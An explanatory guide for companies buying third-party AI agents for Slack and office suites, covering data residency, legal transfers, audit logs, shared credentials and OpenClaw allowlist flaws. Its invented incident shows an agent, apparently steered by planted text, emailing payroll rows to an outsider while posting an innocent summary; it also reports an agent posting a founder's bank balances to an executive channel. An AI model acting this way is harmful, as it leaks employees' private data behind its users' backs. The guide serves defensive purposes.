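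A vendor could keep its promise to store customer data in Frankfurt even if the model runs in Virginia and an engineer in India reads the error logs. The manufacturer might then wrongly tell the purchasing manager in its privacy notice that the data stays in Europe.

Logs are particularly easy to overlook because engineers often set them up separately from the main database. Together AI's customers lost prompts from a store of test samples, which they would not have learned about by asking about the production database.

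### What Slack and Microsoft promise

Slack offers data residency on its Business+ plan and above. Slack says it stores messages, canvases (shared documents), snippets and uploaded files in the chosen region. Residency changes only where Slack stores these types of data. Slack says it processes them, and stores all other types, under its ordinary contract and privacy policy.

Even the stored copies may be in more than one country. Slack (2023) listed France as the backup location for German data and Germany as the backup for French data. When two companies that share a channel have chosen different regions, each company's messages stay in its own region, but Slack keeps a search index for the channel in both. Text from the manufacturer's messages in a channel shared with a US supplier could therefore end up in an index in the United States, even if no agent is involved.

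Slack says that under its data residency offer, it stores a third-party agent's messages in the customer's region, but that where the agent keeps data it takes out of Slack depends on the vendor's policies.

Microsoft's EU Data Boundary commits the company to both storing and processing customer data for its main business services within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), with listed exceptions that can include other companies' models. In January 2026, Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which brought Anthropic's models under Microsoft's contract terms. But Microsoft left those models outside the EU Data Boundary and turned them off by default for customers in the EU, EFTA and the United Kingdom.

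An administrator who turned on these models would therefore have given up the boundary's protection for the requests the models handled, even though employees were still using Copilot. An agent from another vendor falls further outside Microsoft's promise, because the vendor's terms govern the data it receives. Microsoft can change which models it offers and where they run, so administrators should check its current terms before turning on a new one.

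### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't require personal data to stay in Europe, a common misunderstanding that Slack's *Privacy FAQs* also address. It allows a company to send the data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) if the transfer has a legal basis. Two are most relevant to agent vendors:

- The European Commission has decided that the destination protects personal data adequately. For the United States, its 2023 decision covers only companies that have certified under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework.
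- The sender and recipient sign standard contractual clauses, a set of terms written by the Commission. The sender must also assess whether the destination's laws would prevent the recipient from keeping those terms, and add protections such as encryption if necessary.

The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier data-transfer arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the current framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. A vendor that relies on the framework should therefore have standard contractual clauses ready in case it is struck down too.

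These rules apply to the whole chain. The agent vendor needs the customer's authorisation to use a subprocessor, must impose equivalent data protection duties on it, and remains responsible to the customer if the subprocessor fails to meet them. Neither the vendor nor the customer can apply these rules to a company they don't know about. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes that requests took through AI services, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

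When a vendor's European subsidiary lets a separate company outside the European Economic Area view personal data remotely, European regulators treat this as a transfer of the data. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data would have equivalent protection there. A list of data centres therefore may not show every country to which a vendor transfers data, since its support teams may view the data from elsewhere.

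### Who can demand the data

Data stored in Frankfurt is subject to German and EU law, but the company that holds it may also have to obey courts elsewhere. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid legal demand, even if they store it abroad. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval, though he said this had never happened.

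Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order doesn't by itself make a transfer lawful, so the provider needs an international agreement or another ground in the regulation. A US court can therefore demand data that European law forbids a company to release. Since August 2026, authorities in an EU country have also been able to order service providers to produce electronic evidence in criminal cases, even when the provider stores it abroad.

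A customer should therefore ask who owns and controls each company in the chain, as well as where its servers are. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds can limit what a storage company can hand over, but an agent needs readable text while it works.

Courts can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API output that it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to keep possible evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days.

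OpenAI said that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement. It did affect API customers without such an agreement, who could include the vendor of a workplace agent. OpenAI may therefore have had to keep text from the messages of that vendor's customers for longer than the vendor had promised, even though those customers had no part in the lawsuit. The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep some of what it had already saved.

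A provider normally deletes data after a set period, but a court can suspend that deletion. Zero retention offers stronger protection because a provider can't preserve or hand over text it never stored. But Notion's experience with Fireworks shows that a customer needs evidence that the provider has stored nothing.

### Slack's limits on copying

Many workplace search products used to copy a customer's Slack messages into their own index, so the messages were stored in another place. Slack restricted this in May 2025. It limited new commercial apps outside its official directory to one request a minute for a channel's history, with at most 15 messages per request. It also changed its developer terms to forbid exporting Slack data in bulk, keeping long-term copies, building search indexes from it, or using it to train language models.

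At 15 messages a minute, an app can fetch 21,600 a day, so it would need more than six weeks to copy a million messages. An agent that answers questions about recent conversations might work within this limit, but a product that must index years of chat could not.

Kemple writes in *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps* that Slack introduced the request limits to protect customers from "bulk data exfiltration by unvetted third-party applications". Apps in the directory have to meet Slack's security requirements, and Slack can't assess the others. Apps that a company builds for its own use are exempt from the limits, so a customer can still build its own index.

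Kemple argues that Slack's alternative for agents, the Real-time Search API, leaves the data in place and removes the need for duplicates. The vendor then doesn't need a permanent index, but the search results still go to the vendor and the model provider, so the locations and logs of both matter as much as before.

Critics saw a commercial motive. Slack's owner, Salesforce, sells AI agents and search tools that compete with the products it restricted. Glean, a workplace search company, told customers in June 2025 that the changes would hamper their ability to use their own data with their chosen AI platform.

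The security argument for the request limits is convincing because they apply to apps Slack hasn't reviewed and would slow the kind of bulk export that the Drift attackers carried out at Salesforce. The ban on indexes is harder to defend on security grounds alone. An index gives attackers another copy of the messages to steal, but the ban also covers vendors that have passed Slack's review. Those vendors must rely on Slack's search to choose which messages their agents see, and Slack controls both that search and a competing assistant. Customers can therefore benefit from having fewer copies of their messages but lose some choice of supplier.

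### Questions for the vendor

A general question such as "Is our data in the EU?" invites a one-word answer. These questions are harder to answer vaguely, and the contract should include the replies:

1. **For each type of data, where do you store it and where do you process it?** An adequate answer lists messages, prompts, answers, indexes, logs, test samples and backups separately, with a country and a company for each. "We host in Frankfurt" is inadequate because it may describe only the main database.
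2. **Which companies can read our text, including those behind your model provider?** The vendor should name every company down to the one that runs the model. If it uses a router, it should choose the providers itself and rule out resale. It should also give notice before adding a company, at least 30 days for example, and let the customer object.
3. **What happens if the European model service is full or fails?** The request should wait or return an error. If the vendor switches to another region to keep the agent running, the residency promise doesn't hold when demand is high.
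4. **What remains after a request, and for how long?** The answer should give a number of days for each log, index and backup, and explain what happens when a user deletes a Slack message or the customer disconnects the agent. If the vendor claims zero retention, it should identify the contract and the exact service to which this applies, and list any exceptions, such as checks for abuse.
5. **From which countries can staff and contractors view our content?** A good answer names the countries and roles, requires approval for each access and keeps a record of it. "Only authorised personnel" doesn't say where those people are.
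6. **What is the legal basis for each transfer outside the European Economic Area?** The vendor should be able to show a current certification or signed standard clauses for each recipient, together with its assessment of the destination's laws.
7. **Which countries' courts can compel you or your subprocessors to keep or disclose our data?** The answer should identify parent companies. The vendor can promise to challenge unlawful demands and to notify the customer when the law allows it, but a promise never to disclose anything isn't credible.
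8. **How do you check that your suppliers do what they promise?** An audit report helps if it covers the systems in question. The vendor should also send its own decoys through the model service regularly and treat any use of one as an incident.

A customer can run a small version of the last test by creating a decoy credential with no access to anything real, posting it in a private test channel and asking the agent to summarise the channel. If someone later tries to use the credential, the text has leaked somewhere along the chain. If nobody does, the text may still have leaked to someone who hasn't used the credential yet.

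## Audit logs: reconstructing what an agent did

A decoy credential can reveal that text has leaked, but not how. To find out how, a company needs audit logs, which record who or what took each action, on which data, and when.

### An invented incident

Suppose Mara, who is organising a warehouse move, tags a third-party agent in a private Slack channel and asks it to summarise the past week. The company keeps its files and mail in Google Workspace. In Berlin time, the following happens on 9 June:

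1. At 10:02:11, Mara posts her request.
2. At 10:02:14, the agent reads the channel's last 60 messages.
3. At 10:02:19, it opens `payroll-june.xlsx` in Google Drive.
4. At 10:02:31, it emails 40 rows of the file to an outside address.
5. At 10:02:36, it posts an accurate summary in the channel.

Mara sees only the summary. Two days later, a colleague gets a message from a stranger who knows her salary, and the company starts to investigate. Four other companies may hold part of the evidence:

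- **Slack** has Mara's request and the text of the channel. Without them, nobody can show that she asked only for a summary.
- **Google** can show that an app opened the payroll file and sent an email. Without its logs, the company has to take the vendor's word that the agent opened one file and not thirty.
- **The agent's vendor** can connect the request to the actions that followed. Without its log, only the timing links Mara's message to the payroll file.
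- **The model provider** may have the text the model received and the action it proposed. If neither the provider nor the vendor kept that text, it will be hard to tell whether a planted message caused the theft, especially if the attacker has since deleted the message.

Comparing the logs can also reveal a stolen token. If Google recorded a file access but the vendor's log has no run at that time, someone other than the agent probably used its token.

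### The fields that join the records

An investigator can join these records only if they have enough details in common. The vendor's log should contain at least these fields for each action:

| Field | Value in the example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Mara's Slack user ID | Whether a person, a schedule or another program started the run |
| Agent | Its name, version and configuration | Whether someone has changed its instructions since |
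| Credential | An identifier for the OAuth grant, never the token itself | Whose access the agent used, and what to revoke |
| Source content | IDs of the 60 messages and the payroll file | Where to look for planted text |
| Tool call and parameters | "Send email", with the recipient and the attached rows | What the agent did, beyond the type of action |
| Destination | The outside email address | Where the data went |
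| Policy decision | Allowed, no approval required | Whether a safeguard failed or nobody had set one |
| Time | 08:02:31 UTC | The order of events |
| Request identifier | `run-7F31`, repeated on every record | Which actions belong to Mara's request |

The request identifier matters most when an agent handles many requests at once. If it handles five within ten seconds, timestamps won't show which one led it to access a payroll file. Slack and Google each assign their own event IDs, so the vendor has to connect the records by storing Slack's message ID and Google's file ID with its own run number.

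Investigators also need to take care when comparing times, because Slack's log records them as seconds from a fixed date in 1970, while Google's admin console displays them in the time zone of the administrator's browser. An investigator in London would see the email at 09:02, an hour before the Berlin time of Mara's request.

### Administrative changes and data access

A vendor that says it has audit logs may mean only a log of administrative changes, such as new users, permissions and settings. A data access log records when data is read, searched or sent. In Mara's case, an administrative log could show that an administrator connected the agent to Drive in March, but not that the agent opened the payroll file in June.

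The model provider's log may be of the first kind. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes a log of changes to users, projects, keys and settings for companies that build products on OpenAI's models. The log is separate from the content of requests and answers. If the agent's vendor were such a company, the log might help it find out who created a key, but not what the model read about Mara's colleagues.

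### What current logs would show

#### Slack

Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API* describes a log available only to customers on an Enterprise plan. Each entry names a user, an action, the thing it affected and the workspace or organisation where it happened. If an app triggered the event, the entry also gives the app's name and scopes. The log doesn't include message text, so an investigator has to read the channel separately.

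Two agents with the same access could leave very different records of reading a channel, depending on how they connect to Slack. Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions* lists an entry for an AI app that reads a channel through Slack's MCP server, and others for searching, reading threads and sending messages. Its sections on apps, channels and files have no equivalent entry for an app that reads messages through Slack's ordinary interface.

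Slack logs the channel and time of the message that led to an action by its own assistant, Slackbot. Together, these details are close to a shared request identifier, but Slack documents them only for Slackbot.

#### Google Workspace

Google's *OAuth log events* covers both kinds of record. The log shows who granted an app access and with which scopes. It can also show each call the app made, with the user, the method and the size of the response. A response about as large as the payroll file would suggest that the agent received all of it. But the log has no field for the file's name, so the investigator also needs the Drive log to identify the file and the Gmail log to identify the email's recipient.

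The audit logs include the app's calls only in certain editions, among them Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus. On other editions, the company might see the March grant but none of the June calls.

Google has added log fields that mark actions by AI agents, but so far it lists only its own Workspace Studio as supported. An unmarked log entry therefore doesn't mean that a person opened the file.

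#### Microsoft 365

If the company used Microsoft 365, the records would be in Purview, Microsoft's compliance service. According to Microsoft, a log entry for Copilot can list every file and email Copilot accessed, each file's sensitivity label, and whether a policy blocked access. Another field shows whether Microsoft detected prompt injection in a file or message. A negative result is weak evidence that there was no injection, since Microsoft's classifier let the EchoLeak email through.

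Purview's Copilot entries identify prompts and answers by number and don't include their text. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says a separate tool "attempts to retrieve the chat text", so investigators can't count on finding it.

Microsoft's standard auditing includes logs of its own AI products, but Microsoft charges per record to log interactions with other companies' AI apps. An administrator must first turn on billing for those logs. A company that connects a third-party agent with billing off will not have these records if it later needs them.

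#### OpenAI's workspace agents

OpenAI lets companies build agents in ChatGPT and use them in Slack. The logs for these agents come closest to providing the records needed in the example. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), they record the start and end of each run, the agent's messages, its calls to connected apps, the OAuth connection it used, and its reads from and writes to memory. Customers can also retrieve the agent's full configuration and a record of every change to it.

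The list does not mention approvals. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that, by default, an agent asks before it sends or changes anything in a connected app, but its builder can switch this off. The investigator would need to know whether someone approved the email to the outside address or the agent never asked, so a customer should check that the exported records show this.

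Agents work in Slack on ChatGPT Business, Edu and Enterprise accounts, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack*, but OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* limits the compliance logs to Enterprise and Edu. A Business customer could therefore have an incident like Mara's but lack the log that best explains it. Even on Enterprise, an agent in Slack must use shared connections to other apps, so Google's log may show the connection's owner instead of Mara.

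Slack's *Governance and trust* also recommends that developers log the channels an agent accessed, the actions it took, the person who made the request and the model used. Its suggested metrics include the names of the tools an agent called, but not the parameters. A vendor that recorded only those metrics could show that Mara's agent had used a file tool and an email tool, but not which file it opened or who received the email.

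### Delays and retention

| Log | Plan or billing | Usual delay | Available for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack audit log | Enterprise | Not stated | No fixed period stated; nothing from before March 2018 |
| Google OAuth log | Some editions only, for app calls | Up to a few hours | 6 months |
| Microsoft Purview, non-Microsoft AI apps | Pay-as-you-go | Can exceed the 60 to 90 minutes typical of Exchange or Teams | 180 days |
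| OpenAI compliance logs | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Under 30 minutes for 99% of events | 30 days |

These delays limit what a company can learn during an attack. Drive and Gmail events usually appear within a couple of minutes, according to Google, but the OAuth log can take hours. An administrator might see that the payroll file was opened but not learn until much later that an app opened it. Microsoft doesn't commit to a specific time for events to appear, and Google warns that in rare cases an event may never appear, so a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing happened.

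Thirty days of logs is too little for many investigations. When Context.ai reported on 19 April that users' tokens had probably been stolen, a 30-day log would already have lost everything from before 20 March. Gainsight could not trace its stolen tokens even with a year of logs.

OpenAI tells customers who want longer retention to download the logs continuously. Administrators can't change Google's six-month limit, but they can forward log events to Google Cloud and set a different retention period there. A premium version of Microsoft Purview keeps Exchange, SharePoint and OneDrive records for a year, or up to ten years at extra cost. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD, recommends keeping certain types of log for at least seven years. For most companies, keeping basic records of each agent action for a year seems a sensible minimum, since attackers may use a token months after they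 steal it.

Copies of the logs in a separate system also protect against tampering. The Drift attackers deleted their export job at Cloudflare, so an agent's credentials should never allow anyone to delete the logs of its actions.

### The cost of keeping full prompts

The best evidence of prompt injection is the text the model received. If one of the 60 messages contained an instruction to open the payroll file and included the outside address, the investigator has a convincing explanation. But the full record of the run would also contain the payroll data, so the log would be another place to steal it from, like Together AI's store of test samples.

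Exporting the logs can spread the data further. Elastic, which makes log-search software, has an integration that imports OpenAI's agent logs, with fields for the chat history sent to the model and the model's replies. The whole security team might then be able to search a payroll file that only five people could open.

A vendor can reduce this risk by removing sensitive values before storing the text, or by storing only a hash, which is a short code computed from the data. The same data always produces the same code, but nobody can turn the code directly back into the data.

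| Stored form | What the investigator could learn | What a thief could get from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | The planted message, the file's contents and the rows sent | All of it |
| Redacted text | Probably the planted message, but not the salaries | Whatever the redaction missed |
| Hash | Whether a file or message found later is identical to the original | Little, unless the value is easy to guess |

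Redaction software usually searches for patterns such as card or identity numbers. It may miss a salary, which looks like any other number, or remove something the investigator needs. For example, if it blanks out every email address, the record no longer shows where the payroll extract went.

A hash of the email would not match a hash of the whole payroll file, because the email contained only 40 rows. The vendor would have to hash each row separately to show the connection. Short values are also easy to guess from their hashes. There are only about 180,000 whole-euro salaries between €20,000 and €200,000, and a laptop can hash them all and compare the results in under a second. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the vendor stores the key apart from the hashes.

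A workable compromise is to keep the nine fields for at least a year and the full text for a much shorter time, perhaps 30 to 90 days, in an encrypted store that few people can open. Companies can keep keyed hashes after deleting the text. If an attack is discovered after six months, these records would be less helpful than full prompts, but most companies should accept that limitation to avoid keeping a year of payroll data in a log.

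An audit system also needs to record access to the log itself. Elastic's sample records include an entry for a program that listed the available log files, and Slack records when someone searches or exports its audit log. OpenAI lets only a workspace owner grant access to conversation messages.

The customer also has to decide who keeps the full text. A vendor whose model provider retains nothing may still store every prompt in its own logs. If the vendor stores none, the customer needs to capture the text or accept that some incidents will remain unexplained.

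### What SOC 2 and ISO reports establish

Vendors often answer questions about logging with a certificate or an audit report. These can show that a company manages security in an organised way, but they don't guarantee that a customer could reconstruct Mara's incident.

A **SOC 2 Type II** report contains an independent accounting firm's opinion on whether a vendor's controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. It also describes the system, the auditor's tests and any failures. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on a single date. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the vendor chooses whether to include confidentiality and privacy.

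**ISO 27001** certification means that an outside body has audited the company's system for managing information security. The company must assess its risks, choose controls, check that they work and correct failures. **ISO 42001** applies the same approach to developing and using AI. It includes a control on event logs for AI systems but does not require the nine fields above. Neither certificate shows that an agent resists prompt injection.

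The most common problem for a buyer is scope. Suppose a vendor has sold a calendar tool since 2021 and launched its agent in September 2026. A SOC 2 report for January to June can't cover the agent, even though the vendor's name is on the cover. A buyer should check these points:

- The SOC 2 system description, or the scope statement on the ISO certificate, names the agent or clearly includes it. It should also cover the legal entity that signs the contract.
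- The SOC 2 period includes several months in which customers were using the agent. An ISO certificate should be current, and the buyer can confirm it with the body that issued it.
- The report covers the suppliers that run the model and store the tokens. SOC 2 reports often exclude suppliers' controls, in which case the buyer needs those companies' reports too.
- The vendor has explained any failed tests. A failure to remove former employees' access to the log store would matter more here than a late training course.
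- The buyer can carry out the controls that the report assigns to customers, such as reviewing logs or removing unused accounts.
- For ISO certificates, the vendor's "statement of applicability" includes logging. This document lists the controls the company has adopted and its reasons for leaving out others.

Vendors usually share a SOC 2 report only under a confidentiality agreement. A buyer who receives only a badge or a one-page summary can't check most of these points.

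### A test to run during the trial

A customer can find out what the logs contain by staging a harmless version of Mara's incident before signing the contract. It takes two people and about a day:

1. **Prepare the data.** Create a private test channel, a payroll file with invented names and salaries, and an outside mailbox that the company controls. Use the plan the company intends to buy, since a trial on a higher plan may include logs that later disappear.
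2. **Perform known actions.** The first person asks the agent to summarise the channel, open the file and email two rows to the outside mailbox. They then request a second email and refuse approval, start a scheduled run, and have an administrator add a permission and remove it again. They write down the exact time of each action.
3. **Make some requests overlap.** Two employees ask the agent for different files at the same moment. This shows whether the logs can separate their requests.
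4. **Export everything.** Wait until the slowest log has caught up, which for Google's OAuth events may take several hours. Then download the logs from the chat platform, the office suite and the vendor. OpenAI publishes sample scripts for doing this with its compliance logs.
5. **Reconstruct the day.** The second person, who has not seen the list of actions, uses only the exports to fill in the nine fields for each one.
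6. **Compare the two accounts.** Note every missing action, wrong name and unexplained entry, and how long each record took to appear. Search the exports for the invented salaries as well, to see how much sensitive text the logs contain.
7. **Check again after the promised retention period,** if the trial lasts long enough. The records should still be there shortly before the deadline, and any full text should be gone after it.

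The second person should at least be able to tell who asked for the email, which file the rows came from and where they were sent. If that person can't, the customer can ask the vendor to add the missing fields, move to a plan that includes them, or keep the agent away from payroll and similar files until the test succeeds.

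## Shared keys: one credential for many users

Even a complete log can be misleading if several people or agents use the same credential. In October 2026, the tech founder and investor Shane Mac wrote on X that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances in his company's Slack. He said the agent had posted "as me", which means his colleagues would have seen his name above the message.

### A bank balance in the executives' channel

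The agent was a Grok Bot, an "AI teammate" from Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, describes the post as a "monthly financial audit". It listed what Mac was spending on a home gym in a barn, including the septic tank drains, and appeared in the company's executive channel. When Mac complained, the bot apologised and said it would delete the post if it was still up.

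The leak reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) involved no attacker. According to Ancell, Mac's agents shared one cloud computer. *What Is Grok Bot?* (Digital Matters, 2026) describes this computer as permanent, with a browser, files and a terminal. A connection made for one agent could therefore serve the others, and an agent that Mac wanted only for his finances could also post in Slack.

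Sharing is part of the product's appeal. The company's launch text, quoted in *Grok Bot* (Tsai, 2026), describes a "chief of staff" bot that manages specialists for the inbox, expenses, recruiting and other work. Specialists can hand work to each other more easily if they use the same files and logins. On 30 September, the day before the date Mac gives for the leak, the product added bank account connections and bots that a whole team can share (24/7 Wall St., *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls*, 2026).

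Shared access explains how the agent could post in Slack, but not why it chose that channel. Digital Matters also reports that Grok Bots are meant to stop for approval before sending or publishing anything. In Mac's case, either that step didn't happen or it didn't catch the wrong channel. A finance agent with no Slack connection could not have made this mistake.

Giving each agent its own job is a start. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes five bots in the company's own accounting department, each with a "carefully scoped responsibility" such as billing or setting up customer accounts. But a separate job limits an agent's access only if the agent's logins and files are separate too.

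### Four arrangements that vendors call shared

A shared key is one credential used on behalf of several users, agents or customers. Vendors use "shared" for arrangements with very different risks, so a buyer should ask who shares the key and what it gives access to.

| Arrangement | What a theft exposes | Can actions be traced to a person? | Can one customer be cut off alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
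| One bot token for a workspace | One customer's data, within the bot's scopes and channels | Only with the vendor's log, because the platform records the bot | Yes, by revoking that token |
| The builder's connection, used for everyone who talks to the agent | Whatever the builder's grant covers | The connected service records the builder, so the vendor's log has to supply the requester | Yes, but all the agent's users at that customer lose access together |
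| One model-provider key for all customers | Use of the model at the vendor's expense, plus any files or prompts the key can retrieve | The provider may see only the vendor | Not by revoking the key; the vendor has to block the customer in its own software |
| One encryption key for all stored tokens | Nothing by itself, but every customer's tokens if the thief also has the database | The key gives no information about this | Yes, by revoking that customer's tokens; destroying the key would disconnect everyone |

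A bot token for one workspace is often the safest of the four, because someone who steals it gets no other customer's data. The main drawback is that everyone who can talk to the bot can use its access. If the bot is in a private channel, the vendor's software has to stop it from repeating that channel's contents elsewhere.

Some companies give the agent its own account. Method, a financial technology company, set up an OpenClaw agent called Mack much as it would a new employee, with an account and access to Slack, GitHub, Notion and other internal tools. Logs can then separate Mack's actions from those of human staff, but they still can't show which colleague asked for an action unless the agent records who asked.

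A shared model-provider key is less dangerous than it may sound, because it does not give access to customers' Slack or Drive. A thief can use it to run models at the vendor's expense, and can also read customers' text if the provider stores it and the key can retrieve it. If the vendor has uploaded customers' documents to the provider for the agent to search, the key may give access to all of them.

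The encryption key needs the closest scrutiny. Vendors often say that they encrypt stored tokens. Encryption protects the tokens from someone who copies only the database, but not from an intruder who controls the server that decrypts them for everyday use. If the vendor uses a single key, that intruder can decrypt every customer's tokens as easily as one customer's.

### The confused deputy

A shared connection can also cause harm without a theft. The programmer Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the computer's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no right to change the file, but the compiler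 did, and it overwrote the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person making a request and is induced to use that authority for them, whether or not they intend harm.

Suppose Helen is a company's finance director and Tom is a junior analyst:

1. In January, Helen connects an agent to her Google Drive so that colleagues can ask about the expenses policy. The vendor keeps her token and uses it for everyone's requests.
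2. In May, Tom asks the agent in a direct message how much the Leeds office can spend on desks next year.
3. The agent searches Drive with Helen's token. Google checks whether Helen may read the results, and she may.
4. The best match is a draft board paper, which proposes closing the Leeds office in March.
5. The agent tells Tom that there is no budget for desks because the office is due to close.

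Google's permission check worked correctly, but it checked Helen's access instead of that of the person using the agent. If the news in the board paper later spreads, Google's log will show that an app acting for Helen opened the paper, and investigators may start with her.

It's much safer to use Tom's own connection, because Google then never returns the board paper. If the vendor instead instructed the model not to show board papers to junior staff, the model would have to recognise a board paper, know Tom's position and follow the rule every time, even when someone has planted text that contradicts it.

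An easier solution is for Helen to connect only the folder that contains the expenses policy, which all employees can already read. A shared connection is fairly harmless for reading if everyone who can question the agent could already open everything it can access. The standard should be stricter for writing, because an agent that can edit Helen's budget spreadsheet might let Tom change next year's figures just by asking it to.

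Before launch, a company can test whether an agent uses a shared credential or each user's own permissions. One employee creates a harmless file that only she can open, containing a made-up phrase, and a colleague asks the agent about the phrase. If the agent replies with information from the file, it isn't using the colleague's permissions.

Mac's leak was slightly different because the agent had no more authority than Mac, who was entitled to see his own bank balance and to post in the executives' channel. The agent used that authority in front of the wrong audience. Giving each user their own connection would not prevent this. If Helen asked about Leeds in a busy channel, an agent using her connection could show the board paper's contents to everyone there. The agent therefore needs to check who will read the answer as well as who asked the question.

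### OpenClaw and the question of who is asking

A company may keep a powerful agent and restrict who can use it. This works only if the software identifies the sender correctly every time. OpenClaw's Slack component repeatedly failed to do this in 2026.

OpenClaw's operator can keep an allowlist of people whose messages the agent will act on. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026), versions of the Slack component before 2026.8.1 did not enforce this list properly in group direct messages. Someone who wasn't on the list could trigger the agent and reach tools and data meant only for authorised users.

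Suppose Helen runs such an agent, has put only herself on its list, and adds it to a group message with a contractor. The contractor could then give the agent instructions, which it would carry out using Helen's connections. The flaw scored 8.7 out of 10 for severity. An attacker needed an ordinary account and a place in the conversation, but no stolen token and no action by Helen. Installing version 2026.8.1 or later fixes the flaw.

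Three earlier flaws affected the same kind of check:

- Before version 2026.2.14, the handler for Slack's slash commands treated anyone who sent the agent a direct message as authorised if the owner had set direct messages to "open". NVD's *CVE-2026-28392* (2026) explains that this let people run privileged commands despite the allowlist.
- Up to version 2026.2.24, some interactive callbacks, the signals Slack sends when someone uses a control such as a button, could skip the sender check. An unauthorised member of the workspace could use this to add text to a session already in progress, according to CVELogic's *OpenClaw*.
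- The allowlist could match a person's display name, which that person may be able to change. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), an advisory from July, warns that someone could therefore match another user's entry.

Each route into the agent needed its own check, and a mistake in any one check let people bypass the allowlist. Checking a platform's fixed user ID is much better than checking a name, but the software still has to do it for group messages, commands and buttons.

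OpenClaw's developers don't promise that one installation will keep users who distrust each other apart. CVELogic reproduces their position that each gateway, the program that runs the agent and holds its connections, should serve a single "trust boundary", and that people who don't trust each other should have separate gateways or machines. This is a reasonable limit for software that began as a personal assistant. But a company that adds one OpenClaw agent to a workspace with contractors, guests and hundreds of employees is relying on separation that the developers don't offer.

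An allowlist also fails if an attacker takes over the account of someone on it, because the message then comes from an approved user ID. If a company's internal AI tool uses one credential for everybody, the attacker can then reach everything that credential opens. A tool that uses each employee's own access limits the attacker to what the compromised employee could reach.

### Keeping users apart

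With **per-user grants**, each employee connects their own account, and the agent uses the requester's token. The service that holds the data then applies that person's permissions, and an administrator can revoke one employee's access without affecting the others.

Per-user grants have considerable drawbacks. If 300 employees each connect four services, the company has 1,200 grants to approve, monitor and eventually revoke. The vendor also holds more tokens, which together may reach far more than a single well-restricted bot token could. Per-user grants can therefore reduce leaks between colleagues while making a theft at the vendor worse. They also fit scheduled jobs poorly, because nobody is making a request when a report runs at six in the morning. For those jobs, a separate account with access to only the necessary files is usually better than a director's login.

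**Token exchange** carries the requester's identity from one service to the next without leaving the agent with a broad token. The OAuth standard for it dates from 2020. When Tom asks for a file, the agent sends an authorisation server a token that represents Tom, along with proof of its own identity. The server checks whether this agent may act for Tom, then issues a new token, which it can restrict to one file service and a few minutes. The new token can name Tom as the user and the agent as the program acting for him, so the file service can apply Tom's permissions and log both names.

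This is probably the best arrangement in theory, but the file service has to accept tokens from that authorisation server, and someone has to maintain the rules about which agent may act for whom. A company can do this more easily for its own systems than for a dozen outside services. The agent also stops working if the authorisation server goes down.

#### MCP's rule on passing tokens through

An MCP server often sits between an agent and another service, such as a file store. In the simplest design, the server forwards the agent's token to the file store. Developers call this token passthrough, and MCP's authorization specification has forbidden it since the June 2025 version. A server must accept only tokens issued for it, and must obtain a separate token if it needs access to the file store.

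Passthrough is dangerous because a token meant for one service also works at others. A thief who copies it from a poorly secured server could use it elsewhere, and the file store can't reliably distinguish the agent's requests from the MCP server's.

The rule does not specify whose authority the second token carries, so an MCP server could follow it exactly and still use Helen's connection to the file store for every employee. A vendor's statement that it complies with MCP therefore does not rule out a shared credential.

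MCP's security guidance also covers a confused deputy problem that can arise when one MCP server connects many agents to an outside service under a single app identity. After a user approves that identity once, the outside service may skip the consent page the next time. An attacker who registers a hostile program with the MCP server could exploit the earlier approval to get access without the user's consent. The guidance therefore requires such a server to ask for the user's consent separately for each program. This is a minor inconvenience for employees, who see one more consent page.

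### Making a stolen token less useful

**Short-lived tokens** limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy, but they help little if the thief also has the refresh token. The vendor should keep refresh tokens in a separate, more restricted store and accept that a failed renewal will sometimes interrupt an agent mid-job.

**Tokens bound to one client**, unlike the tokens stolen from Drift, don't work on a thief's own server if the thief has copied only the token. The vendor's server holds a private key, and the token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key. The server uses the private key to sign a short proof for each request, and the platform rejects the request if the signature doesn't match the fingerprint.

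A vendor cannot introduce bound tokens alone, because the platform has to issue them and check the signatures. Bound tokens also fail against an intruder who controls the vendor's running server and can have it sign requests. Special hardware can stop the intruder from copying the private key and using it later, but not from using it while they still control the server.

### Keeping customers apart

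A vendor can create a separate model-provider key for each customer, or at least a separate project with its own storage and spending limit. It can then revoke one customer's key without affecting the others and trace unusual spending to a particular account. A vendor with 1,000 customers has 1,000 keys to create, replace and delete, so it has to automate the work. Separate keys also provide little isolation if the vendor keeps them all in one settings file.

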